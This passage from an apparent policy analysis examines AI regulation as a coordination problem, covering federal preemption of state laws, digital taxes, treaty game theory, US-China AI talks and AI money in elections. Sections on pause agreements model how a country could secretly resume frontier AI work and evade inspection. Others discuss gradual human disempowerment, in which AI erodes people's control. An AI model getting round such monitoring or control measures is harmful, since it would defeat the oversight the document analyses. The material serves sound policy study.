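The states have not behaved as they would if they were caught in the trap. An AI company can move to another state more easily than to another country, yet states have kept passing AI laws. Connecticut's legislature passed one on AI in employment, consumer services and platforms for young people in May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). California enacted more than a dozen technology laws in 2025, according to Butler's *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025). Butler runs the privacy group EPIC and opposes preemption, but supporters of preemption agree that states have been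 active, and complain that there are too many state rules. Congress would have little to override if competition between states had kept rules weak.

One reason may be that many of these laws are destination-based, so a company can't avoid Connecticut's rules for its residents by moving to Texas. It may therefore prefer to ask Congress for help.

The federal government does face a foreign rival. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that 50 sets of rules would stifle innovation and endanger America's lead, according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The March proposal partly fits that concern, since it would stop states from regulating AI development but let them enforce general laws on fraud and child protection and decide where companies put data centres.

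Other choices fit it less well. The March proposal would also stop states from penalising developers when other people use their products illegally, which would save developers money but is only indirectly connected with staying ahead of China. Colorado's original law dealt mainly with discrimination by systems that decide about jobs, loans and similar matters, so weakening it would do little to make new models more capable.

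Chip sales are a better test, because advanced chips matter more to China's position in AI than a disclosure law in Colorado does. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A government that put its lead over China first would be unlikely to allow these sales. Supporters say the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, so the evidence isn't conclusive, but it suggests that companies' wishes affect policy even when they conflict with the argument about rivals.

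Other supporters of preemption want one national rule instead of fifty state rules. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said that conflicting requirements fall hardest on small businesses. For example, some online safety laws require a company to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data it may collect to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is the fragmentation problem that Lancieri and colleagues described, and a strict national law would solve it just as well as a weak one.

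The June proposal would require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and let independent auditors check every six months that they followed them. Violations could cost $1 million a day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The audits would be a stronger requirement than anything in most states' own laws. But the proposal would also prevent states from responding to a new danger in how companies build AI. Both the audits and this restriction on states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

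Colorado's retreat has at least three explanations. Its governor, Jared Polis, had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024. Companies lobbied against it, and one of them sued. The federal government then joined the case and threatened to withhold broadband money. To distinguish between these explanations, we could look at which provisions lawmakers dropped, whether they had agreed to drop them before the Justice Department became involved, and whether states less dependent on the broadband money made similar changes. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported in May that the federal government had carried out only part of the president's order and that states were still legislating, so federal pressure was not enough to make states give way generally.

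### Taxes that Canada and India dropped

Digital services taxes are a clearer example of coercion. Canada's was a 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users. A company couldn't escape it by moving its headquarters, so by the reasoning of the two-country game, Canada could have kept the tax even if no other country had one. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, President Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Two days later, Canada announced that it would drop the tax, and the talks resumed.

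Canada gave way because its exporters sell so much to the United States. No company had moved, and no other country had attracted Canada's users with a lower tax. The parliamentary budget office had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. Canada exports more than C$500 billion of goods to the United States each year, so losing even 0.3% of those sales would have cost exporters as much as the tax was expected to raise in a year.

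India also abolished its 6% tax on online advertising in April 2025, during trade negotiations with Washington. But Britain kept its 2% digital services tax in the trade agreement it reached with the United States that May. This difference is consistent with coercion, because Canada depends on American customers much more than Britain does, but it does not prove coercion, since the three taxes and negotiations differed in many other ways.

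A trap among equals and coercion by one powerful country need different responses. If Canada and the United States had been undercutting each other's taxes, both would have gained from agreeing to stop. But the American government wanted Canada's tax gone, so it had no reason to accept a treaty that preserved it. Canada's best hope would be to act with other countries that want such taxes, so that the United States would have to threaten all of them at once.

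Destination-based rules protect a government from companies that threaten to leave, but not from retaliation by the country where those companies are based. This is the biggest weakness in the argument that such rules let governments act alone. A foreign government has less reason to retaliate against a rule that costs its companies little, so a limit on notifications after midnight may be safer than a large tax on advertising revenue. Europe's cases against addictive design could test this, because the proposed changes would affect how American companies make money.

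### When strict rules spread

The third prediction concerns the direction in which rules spread. Strict rules have sometimes spread upwards, which the political scientist David Vogel named the "California effect" after the state's standards for car exhaust. California was allowed to set stricter standards than the national ones, and federal law later let other states copy them, which more than a dozen did. Carmakers had already designed cars to meet California's standards because they were unwilling to lose its buyers.

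The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect in 2012, argued that it occurs when companies can't afford to leave a large market that regulates them and making separate versions of their product would cost more than following that market's rules everywhere. The second condition explains why evidence on the Brussels effect is so mixed. When Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft and Facebook both wanted to keep their European users. Microsoft extended the main rights in the law to its customers around the world, but Facebook moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Australia from its Irish company to its American one, which took them outside the European law.

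Companies can cheaply make separate versions of a feed, so Europe's rules on addictive design may protect Europeans without changing much elsewhere. Other governments can still copy the rules, and they would learn from Europe whether a redesign was technically possible and how much revenue companies lost from it.

The California effect also depends on the national government allowing it. In June 2025, Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission for California's latest rules on electric cars and trucks, and California sued. States that had adopted those rules would lose them too. So when states don't follow one another in adopting stricter rules, the reason may sometimes be that the national government blocked them.

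The best evidence of upward spread in AI regulation concerns disclosure. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, and in December Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its maximum fine fell from $30 million to $3 million, but companies will have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

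Companies can't easily limit their compliance with this kind of rule to one state. Once a developer publishes a safety plan for California, people everywhere can read it, and writing a different one for New York would look strange. Congress could then adopt the same requirement nationally without adding much to what companies already do. The June proposal in Congress included this requirement and added audits.

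The latest version of that proposal, the FRONTIER Act, could determine whether strict state rules keep spreading. One section would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, third-party audits or incident reporting. In November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would leave any stricter state law in place. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to her changes by the start of December. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves the chances of floor preemption, though President Trump could veto the bill.

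The choice would matter immediately in Utah. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish their safety procedures, report incidents to the authorities and protect whistleblowers. The original version of the FRONTIER Act would block much of it. If the national law set only a minimum standard, Utah could enforce the parts of the bill that went further.

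## Agreements between governments

A government that can withstand retaliation can protect its users from a feed without anyone else's help. It can't protect its citizens from a catastrophe that starts in another country, and it may hesitate to tax automation if foreign firms pay no such tax. In these cases, one government's lax rules are a negative externality for other countries. In the original two-country game, a country gets 4 when both are strict, 8 when it alone is lax, −12 when it alone is strict and −2 when both are lax. So if both are strict and one relaxes its rules, it gains 4 and the other loses 16.

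A corrective tax of 16 would solve this problem, just as a charge of $999 would solve it for a fish farm. But no authority can tax governments the way a government can charge a fish farm, so governments can only penalise one another.

### What a penalty changes

Suppose a country that is lax alone loses 6 to trade sanctions. The table shows what one country now gets.

| | Other country is strict | Other country is lax |
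|---|---|---|
| This country is strict | 4 | −12 |
| This country is lax | 2 | −2 |

With any penalty above 4, neither country gains by relaxing its rules while the other is strict, so joint strictness is stable. Joint laxity is also stable, because if one country is lax, the other still gets −12 by being strict and −2 by being lax, and two lax countries cannot punish each other. Both would prefer to be strict together, but each has to trust the other to be strict.

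How much trust a government needs depends on the penalty. If the penalty is *p* and the government thinks the other country will be strict with probability *q*, strictness is the better choice when

(6 + *p*)*q* > 10

With a penalty of 6, strictness is the better choice only if the government is at least 83% sure that the other country will also be strict. With a penalty of 14, 50% is enough. The strict country could also receive the penalty as compensation. A payment of more than 10 would make strictness better whatever the other country did, but the lax country would have to agree to pay it.

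Governments can avoid the risk of going first by making their promises conditional. If a treaty takes effect only once both countries have ratified it, a government that ratifies alone keeps its lax rules and gets a payoff of −2 instead of −12. Some terms of Meta's settlement with the American states were similarly conditional on what rivals accepted.

A country could still sign and then cheat. Suppose the payoffs are annual, the treaty lasts ten years, and the only punishment is that the other country drops its own rules once it notices. A country that cheats from the start and goes unnoticed for *d* years gets 8*d* − 2(10 − *d*), compared with 40 for keeping its word. Cheating from the start is therefore worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than six years. But a country that cheats in the final year faces no later punishment, which is a reason not to give such a treaty an end date.

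### An experiment with racing players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants recruited online and asked each to act as a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

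A winner who had made unsafe moves might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk rose with the share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 90% maximum, two players who always chose safe development in a nine-round race would earn 59 points each, while two who always chose unsafe development would earn about 7 each on average. But a player who made one unsafe move against a rival who always played safe would win the race and earn about 99 points on average.

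Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. After the first round, players in both groups made unsafe moves about 56% of the time. The share was 64% with a 10% maximum, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. The difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

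In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs, players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their rival had made one. The odds were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, so a player who would otherwise make an unsafe move half the time would do so about 65% to 70% of the time. This result was statistically significant in all four main regressions that tested it. But in another analysis, which accounted for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed significance.

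The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safe development, each extra step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the four regressions. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern weakened or reversed.

The players were strangers competing for small sums, and a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk. They also couldn't sign an agreement or inspect each other's work. The experiment therefore can't show how governments would behave under a treaty. But if governments also respond mainly to what their rivals have just done, one visible breach could quickly lead to others.

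### Barrett's conditions

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that a treaty no court or police force will enforce can last only if it enforces itself. Each country must do better by joining than by staying out, and better by complying than by cheating. The other members must also be willing to carry out any punishment they threaten, which they won't be if punishing hurts them more than ignoring the offence. The members also should not be able to do better by renegotiating the terms together.

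The lake with ten countries shows how demanding these conditions are. Ordering filters costs a country's farms $30,000 a month and brings every country $10,000. Suppose the members of a pact order filters only if this makes them better off as a group. Three members would break even, so they wouldn't order filters. Four would gain $10,000 each, and none would leave, because the other three would then stop ordering filters. A fifth member could save $30,000 by leaving and lose only $10,000, since the other four would continue. The pact therefore stops at four members, and the ten countries together have a net gain of $280,000 a month, compared with $700,000 under full cooperation.

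In Barrett's models, self-enforcing treaties tend to attract few members or require little of them where cooperation would help most.

Trade restrictions can change the outcome. Suppose every member refuses to buy fish from countries outside the pact, and each refusal costs an outsider $4,000 a month. Joining costs a country $20,000 a month after counting its own benefit from the filters, so it will join once six others have. The remaining countries then follow, and none gains by leaving. The pact either stays small or covers the whole lake, so its founders have to bring membership to six before other countries will join on their own.

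### Ozone, company taxes and the climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used trade in this way. It restricted members' trade with non-members in these chemicals and some products containing them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers, and a factory had little to gain by moving to such a country. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, so no government had to go first. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

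Other features made the task unusually easy. Manufacturers found affordable substitutes, and richer countries set up a fund to pay poorer ones' extra costs. American officials estimated that cutting the chemicals would benefit the United States, the largest consumer, far more than it cost, even if no other country did the same. Its position was therefore closer to the example of the lake with two countries, where each government would order filters whatever the other did.

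The global minimum corporate tax uses a different penalty. Suppose a large company earns $100 million in profit in a country that taxes profits at 5%, and its head office is in a country that applies the 15% minimum. Ignoring some deductions, the low-tax country collects $5 million and the home country collects the remaining $10 million. The company saves nothing by moving its profits there, and the low-tax country gives up $10 million it could have collected. Ireland, long a low-tax base for multinationals, introduced a 15% minimum for large companies in 2024.

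If a company's home country does not collect the missing tax, other countries where the company operates can collect it. This threat is credible because a country that carries it out gains revenue. A government therefore can't protect its companies by staying out of the agreement.

The United States objected to foreign governments taxing its companies in this way, and in 2025 Congress considered higher taxes on investors from countries that did. That June, the other G7 members agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned elsewhere. The wider group of governments accepted the exemption in January 2026. Low-tax countries can still charge American companies 15% on profits earned there. The agreement removed much of the reward for undercutting other countries' tax rates, but governments weakened it under the threat of retaliation from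 the largest economy.

Climate agreements have had weaker penalties. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was on course to miss its target. Neither faced a penalty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments set their own targets and face no sanction if they miss them. The United States has left that agreement twice. Nearly every part of an economy uses energy, so cutting off trade with all non-members would also be very expensive for members.

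The European Union has applied a narrower penalty since 2026. It charges importers of goods such as steel and cement for the carbon emitted in producing them, and reduces the charge if the producers have already paid a carbon price at home. A foreign government's carbon price therefore costs its exporters less, but only on goods they sell to the EU.

### Which AI harms a treaty could address

Barrett's conditions lead to different conclusions for different AI harms:

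| Problem | Can other governments see compliance? | How many countries need to agree? | Can members penalise outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds and companion chatbots that harm local users | Partly, because they can test the product but can't easily see what the company optimises | None for a local rule, but several to resist retaliation | Each country can already restrict a company's access to its users |
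| Too much automation | Poorly, because the evidence is in foreign firms' payroll and purchasing records | The main trading partners | Partly, with a charge at the border |
| A race to build the most capable models | Large data centres are visible, but research is much less so | At first, mainly the United States and China | Yes, while few companies can make the best chips |

Countries would need a treaty on feeds mainly to defend one another against threats like the one that made Canada drop its digital services tax. Such a treaty might not withstand American pressure, which won an exemption from the minimum tax even though more than 130 governments had backed the original deal.

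The top-up idea could also apply to automation. In the layoff model, a country that wanted firms to pay $28 per automated task could charge $18 per task at the border on goods from a country that charged $10. But the number of tasks AI performed is much harder to estimate than the carbon a steel mill emits. Customs officials can't work it out by inspecting a shipment of shoes, so they would need the foreign firm's records, and the firm's government would have little reason to help.

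Controls on chips are the closest thing AI has to the Montreal Protocol's trade limits. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a possible agreement that would limit the computing power companies use for training, gather large chips in fewer places, restrict research and include international inspections. The paper recommends that governments start tracking chips and keep the supply chain concentrated, so that restraint remains possible if they later decide they need it.

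So far, though, the United States has used chip controls to stay ahead of China. A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade limits by joining the treaty, but China can't get better chips by signing a safety agreement, because no such agreement is on offer. The controls may also become less effective as a penalty. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they could buy under licence because they were trying to develop their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought the companies were probably many years behind.

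### How long a pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the earlier model of racing labs to two countries that agree to pause their most advanced AI. Both stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. Gan examines how long each country would have to respond if the other secretly resumed capability work.

In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances in secret and meets no response gets 3.2, leaving the other with 0.6. If the other country discovers the breach in time, it restarts its own programme, and both get 1.0. Cheating therefore stops paying when the chance of discovery in time reaches

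(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

Inspectors don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat, because a country that gains from the pause has something to lose by cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, and a government may find that too dangerous.

The time available depends on how quickly the weaker country could catch up. It starts six months behind, but 81% of its progress comes from discoveries that spread from the leader. That flow shrinks as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep installing chips while they pause work on improving their models, so a secret programme that began a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would need 5.7.

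Catching a cheat faster requires more intensive monitoring, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement and won't pay more than that to monitor it. With Gan's assumed costs, this buys enough monitoring as long as there are at least 6.9 months to respond. After 18.9 months, less time than that is available, and voluntary cooperation is no longer possible.

| Change to the example | How long the agreement can hold |
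|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It fails from the start |

The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. None of these variants would sustain a five-year pause. In the model, limiting new computing power would also help, because growth in computing power shortens the time to respond. An agreement would be harder between more equal rivals. If the weaker country had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, too little time for the monitoring in the example.

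Even a short pause could be valuable. In Gan's simulation, the probability of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, and 27% if both first pause for 12 months. These figures assume that the danger ends in both countries as soon as one of them completes the takeoff. With a 24-month pause, the probability is 7% under this assumption, but 79% if the other country continues until it completes its own takeoff.

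Gan presents the payoffs as illustrations and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and strategic control. In the model, being overtaken is also a decisive loss. But in the simulation, if the leader pauses for 36 months and the other country secretly overtakes it, the leader still reaches the final milestone first after resuming. The dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it as a weapon. Even when the conditions for cooperation hold, racing remains a stable outcome, as joint laxity did in the game with a penalty.

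Monitoring may also have drawbacks that the model leaves out, since inspectors who can see whether a country is cheating may learn secrets whose exposure would weaken its security. Research is harder to inspect than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check that nobody was doing banned research, and suggests that an agreement might also have to ban research that would undermine inspection. One example is research into training a model across many scattered sites, which would make the training harder to detect.

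### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in September 2026 they began a new dialogue on it as part of wider economic negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the teams, which agreed to set up a channel for communicating about major AI incidents, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would resume by November. The two governments later scheduled the next round for 27 November.

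The aims of US-China cooperation on AI are modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) listed shared testing methods and direct alerts about serious incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect comprehensive rules. One, Paul Triolo, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Another, Kyle Chan, gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

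Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

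These agreements contain little to enforce by Barrett's standard. The military promise has no agreed definition, inspection or penalty. An alert channel is more likely to last because it requires less of governments. A government whose AI has gone wrong may want to assure its rival that the incident is not an attack, but it may also want to hide an embarrassing failure.

The two countries continued to compete before and during the talks. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit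 in Miami.

Neither the incident channel nor the military promise covers the diffuse harms of feeds and chatbots. A hacked hospital is an obvious reason to send an alert, but a population's sleep can get a little worse each year without any incident to report.

Shared testing methods could be more useful, if the two governments extended them to such harms. They could agree on how to measure whether a chatbot flatters its users or encourages dependence, and each could then use the test in its own rules. With a common test, unlike with a pause, neither government would lose anything if the other withdrew.

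## Harms that weaken the institutions meant to correct them

Even a government with no rivals could fail to correct a proxy harm if the harm damaged the government's ability to act. Factory smoke makes people ill, but it doesn't stop legislatures from voting, courts from hearing cases or inspectors from measuring emissions. A government that waits ten years to regulate the smoke can still pass the same law, although more people will have fallen ill by then.

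To correct a harm, a government needs voters who notice it and can agree on what to do, and officials who understand the product. Feeds and chatbots may differ from other harmful products because they can weaken these abilities. If a feed makes people trust one another less, they will find it harder to agree on a rule for feeds. If an agency replaces its caseworkers with software, it may have nobody left who can tell when the software is wrong. In such cases, waiting lets the harm continue and also makes the remedy harder to apply.

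### Why a state might stop needing its citizens

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest version of this argument. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but also because they need people to work and pay taxes. A government that let its schools and hospitals collapse would soon have less to spend, regardless of who won the next election.

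If AI could do most jobs more cheaply than people, this second reason would weaken. The government could tax the owners of the AI instead of workers, and a general strike would no longer be a serious threat. AI systems would also produce much of what people read and watch, and officials would rely on them to draft laws and decide cases. Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. For example, richer companies could have more influence over public opinion and political decisions, and those decisions could make the companies richer still. People could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize power.

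Tax revenue can serve as a proxy for citizens' welfare, much as session length does for a feed's value to its users. A government that pursues revenue has had to keep its people reasonably healthy and educated, because they produce it. Once it can raise the money without them, revenue no longer tracks their welfare.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future with states that live on oil, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in how they are governed. Norway fits the theory less well, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. So it may matter a great deal whether citizens have secure political rights before the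 money arrives.

The steps in the argument have very different support:

| Step | Support so far |
|---|---|
| States serve citizens partly because they need their work and taxes | An argument from history, which the oil states support only in part |
| AI greatly reduces that need | A forecast; in 2025, income and payroll taxes still supplied over 80% of US federal revenue |
| Money, culture and politics reinforce one another | People have observed single links, such as companies' spending on elections, but not the whole cycle |
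| The loss becomes irreversible | An argument only |

The second step could begin before AI replaces anyone outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, but their human members adopt the assistant's judgements in place of their own, important work could drift away from human values even while humans hold every job. This is also a prediction, which the study did not observe.

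### Would everybody lose power?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, accepts that wages may disappear but doubts that people in general would lose control. It argues that if AI does all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and the owners are people. It thinks a more likely result is that a few owners and officials hold most of the power. These people would be hard to push aside if their AI systems told them the truth, because there would be few enough of them to agree on a way out. The critique guesses that an outcome where AI developers solve alignment but everybody still loses power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

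This is little comfort to someone harmed by a feed. If power passes to the owners of the largest AI companies, the people a remedy would restrain will hold that power.

*Also very rough response*, a reply by one of the paper's authors, argued that formal power can become empty. The British still pay their taxes to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in how the money is spent. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through open conflict. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so the comparison suggests an open struggle with AI rather than a gradual slide. A further reply argued that people who live on investments or benefits depend more on the state's continued protection than people who live on wages. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

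The two sides also disagree about culture. According to the critique, people with money will pay for things that are good for them, and others will copy those who flourish. The reply is that culture largely determines what people want. The students who kept their TikTok accounts while wishing that nobody had one also suggest that demand can sustain a product its own users would vote to remove.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) objects that Kulveit and colleagues never show why AI systems would collude against people. American and Chinese systems, for instance, seem unlikely to cooperate much. But the mechanism doesn't require collusion. The fish farmers in Alexander's example ruin their lake without conspiring. The blog's stronger objection is that cheap copies of leading models could spread ownership widely, and many owners would check one another.

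Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more generally that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback always makes things worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In reality, people who feel threatened organise, and their opposition can slow or reverse a trend. The American elections of 2026 gave some evidence of both the feedback that worsens a trend and the feedback that counters it.

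### Money in elections

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It favours light regulation and a single national approach to AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that it had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Meta separately planned to put $65 million into state elections. Leading the Future advertised on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, sometimes without mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

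The cryptocurrency industry had used this strategy successfully. According to Newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει*, its super PAC spent nearly $200 million in 2024 and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had promoted the state's new AI law, to make an example of him. He lost his congressional primary in June.

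By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC. But it gave most of its money to candidates who were already expected to win, so that record is weak evidence of its influence. In November, most of the candidates it backed in close races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. They included a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whom two AI-linked committees had spent $4.8 million backing (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). These defeats don't show that the money had no effect, because Republicans did badly across the country.

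The spending did provoke opposition. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported in June that the spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Brockman and his wife cancelled a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees who wanted stricter rules criticised it. Jedlička finds this kind of response missing from the theory.

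Much of the money on the other side also came from an AI company. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI. Groups on that side had spent more by late June, nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). In July, though, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found them far behind the industry in fundraising. Because AI companies are divided, the money does not all support one position, but the campaign for regulation depends partly on a company that would itself be regulated.

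The effect that should worry us most is deterrence, which election results can't measure. Spending $8 million against each of the 435 members of the House would cost about $3.5 billion, but spending it against one legislator may be enough to persuade others not to sponsor a bill, and there is no record of the bills they would have written. We could look for deterrence by comparing the bills sponsored by legislators in safe and vulnerable seats before and after Bores lost. So far, states have kept passing AI laws, so any deterrent effect has been far from complete.

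### What agencies know

To regulate a ranking model, an agency needs to know how the model works and how it affects people, but the company has the engineers and the experimental results. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues accept that industry participation is important to policymaking, but warn that it can lead to regulatory capture. Even without bribery, officials who hear about a product's risks only from its maker may come to see those risks as the maker does. Money makes the imbalance worse. The super PAC Leading the Future alone raised more than twice the $55 million that the US government guaranteed its standards institute for AI research in 2026.

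The same dependence existed before AI. America's aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and did not fully understand a new flight-control system. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress was still able to order closer supervision, but it did so only after an obvious disaster, and slow harms don't produce one.

Agencies also need to know what the public thinks, and AI can interfere with that. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality board voted on rules that would set fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its staff estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board normally received a handful of comments on an issue, but it received more than 20,000 opposing these rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The board rejected the rules by seven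 votes to five.

Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the agency's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, but the evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Nobody has established how CiviClick used AI, and five replies are too few to show how many messages were false. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Elected officials have called for an investigation, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) from the Sierra Club, which had supported the rules.

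Even if most of the emails were genuine, the episode could do lasting damage. Officials who suspect that software wrote their correspondence may start to ignore all of it, including letters from people who have no other way to reach them.

### Systems that are expensive to remove

A government may also keep a harmful system because too many people rely on it. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations that replace staff with AI see the savings at once, but not the loss of the skills they would need to supervise the AI or manage without it. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) describes how this loss can go unnoticed because each person in a chain assumes that somebody else still understands the work. It usefully proposes checking whether the responsible person or institution can still explain a decision, answer a challenge to it, and repair the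 process if it turns out to be harmful.

Suppose a welfare office replaces its caseworkers with an AI system that wrongly rejects valid claims, costing claimants $10 million a year. Going back would cost $20 million immediately, and $15 million more for every year that passes, as the former caseworkers take other jobs and forget the rules. If the government counts the next five years of avoided harm, worth $50 million, it will go back only while the cost is below that. It has

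(50 − 20)/15 = 2 years

to decide. If researchers need three years to prove the harm, going back will by then cost $65 million, and the government will keep a system that it wishes it had never bought.

Now suppose the office pays $1 million a year for a small team that still decides some claims by hand, and this keeps the annual rise in the cost of going back to $5 million. The government then has six years. When the evidence arrives after three years, the government can pay $35 million to avoid $50 million of harm. The evidence might arrive sooner, because researchers could compare the team's decisions with the system's.

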